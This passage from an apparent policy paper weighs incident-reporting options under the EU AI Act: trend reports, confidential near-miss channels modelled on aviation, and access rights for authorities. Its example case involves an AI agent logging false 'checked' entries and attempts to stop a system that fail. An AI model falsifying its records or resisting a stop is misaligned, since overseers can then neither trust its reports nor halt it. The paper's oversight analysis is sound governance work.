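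Trend reports would suit stage 1 better than a trigger for single events. Gomez and colleagues propose them for harms that continue at a low level, modelled on how banks track fraud losses and act when these exceed a set tolerance. The benefits firm could report when false entries or failed pauses rise significantly above the declared rate. To measure the rate, it would need an independent log, which it should have anyway. Trend reports would miss a rare but dangerous failure, so the legislature would also have to require a report whenever a stop does not work.

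Confidential reports would help find patterns that no company can see alone. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while no widely adopted system does so for AI. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap across the jurisdictions they mapped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats coverage of near misses and precursors as a criterion of good incident reporting, separate from whether reporting is compulsory by law.

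The American aviation system shows that people will use a confidential reporting channel if it protects them. NASA runs the system, which has collected well over a million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules but generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In Europe, the Commission or a national authority could invite confidential reports about AI without a change to the Act, but firms would hesitate to send evidence of a breach to the body that can fine them. Authorities can already count self-reporting in a firm's favour when they set a fine, but a guarantee of protection would require legislation.

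Voluntary reports are also biased. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but a caseworker who relies on a false record may never find out. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer reports. The reports could reveal new kinds of failure, but the authority could not use them to estimate how common those failures are.

Restoring the wording "might have led or might lead" would be the simplest amendment and probably the worst of these options. It would bring back the problem of too many reports, apply the seven-day rule to minor events and overlap heavily with Article 20(2). The legislature has also just used the Omnibus to postpone and lighten the high-risk rules, so it is unlikely to add a broad new duty before those rules apply in December 2027.

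It would be more workable for the Commission to start with guidance on Article 20(2) and a confidential reporting channel, which it could prepare before that date. If the legislature reopens the Act later, it could add compulsory trend reports and a narrow duty to report failed attempts to stop a system. It could use the reports collected in the meantime to judge whether those duties are worth the burden.

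None of these remedies helps if the provider relies on the agent's false records, because it will not know it has anything to report. Perez proposes giving supervisory authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. In the benefits case, an authority with that right could compare the "checked" entries with the access log without waiting for the firm or the city to notice the mismatch.
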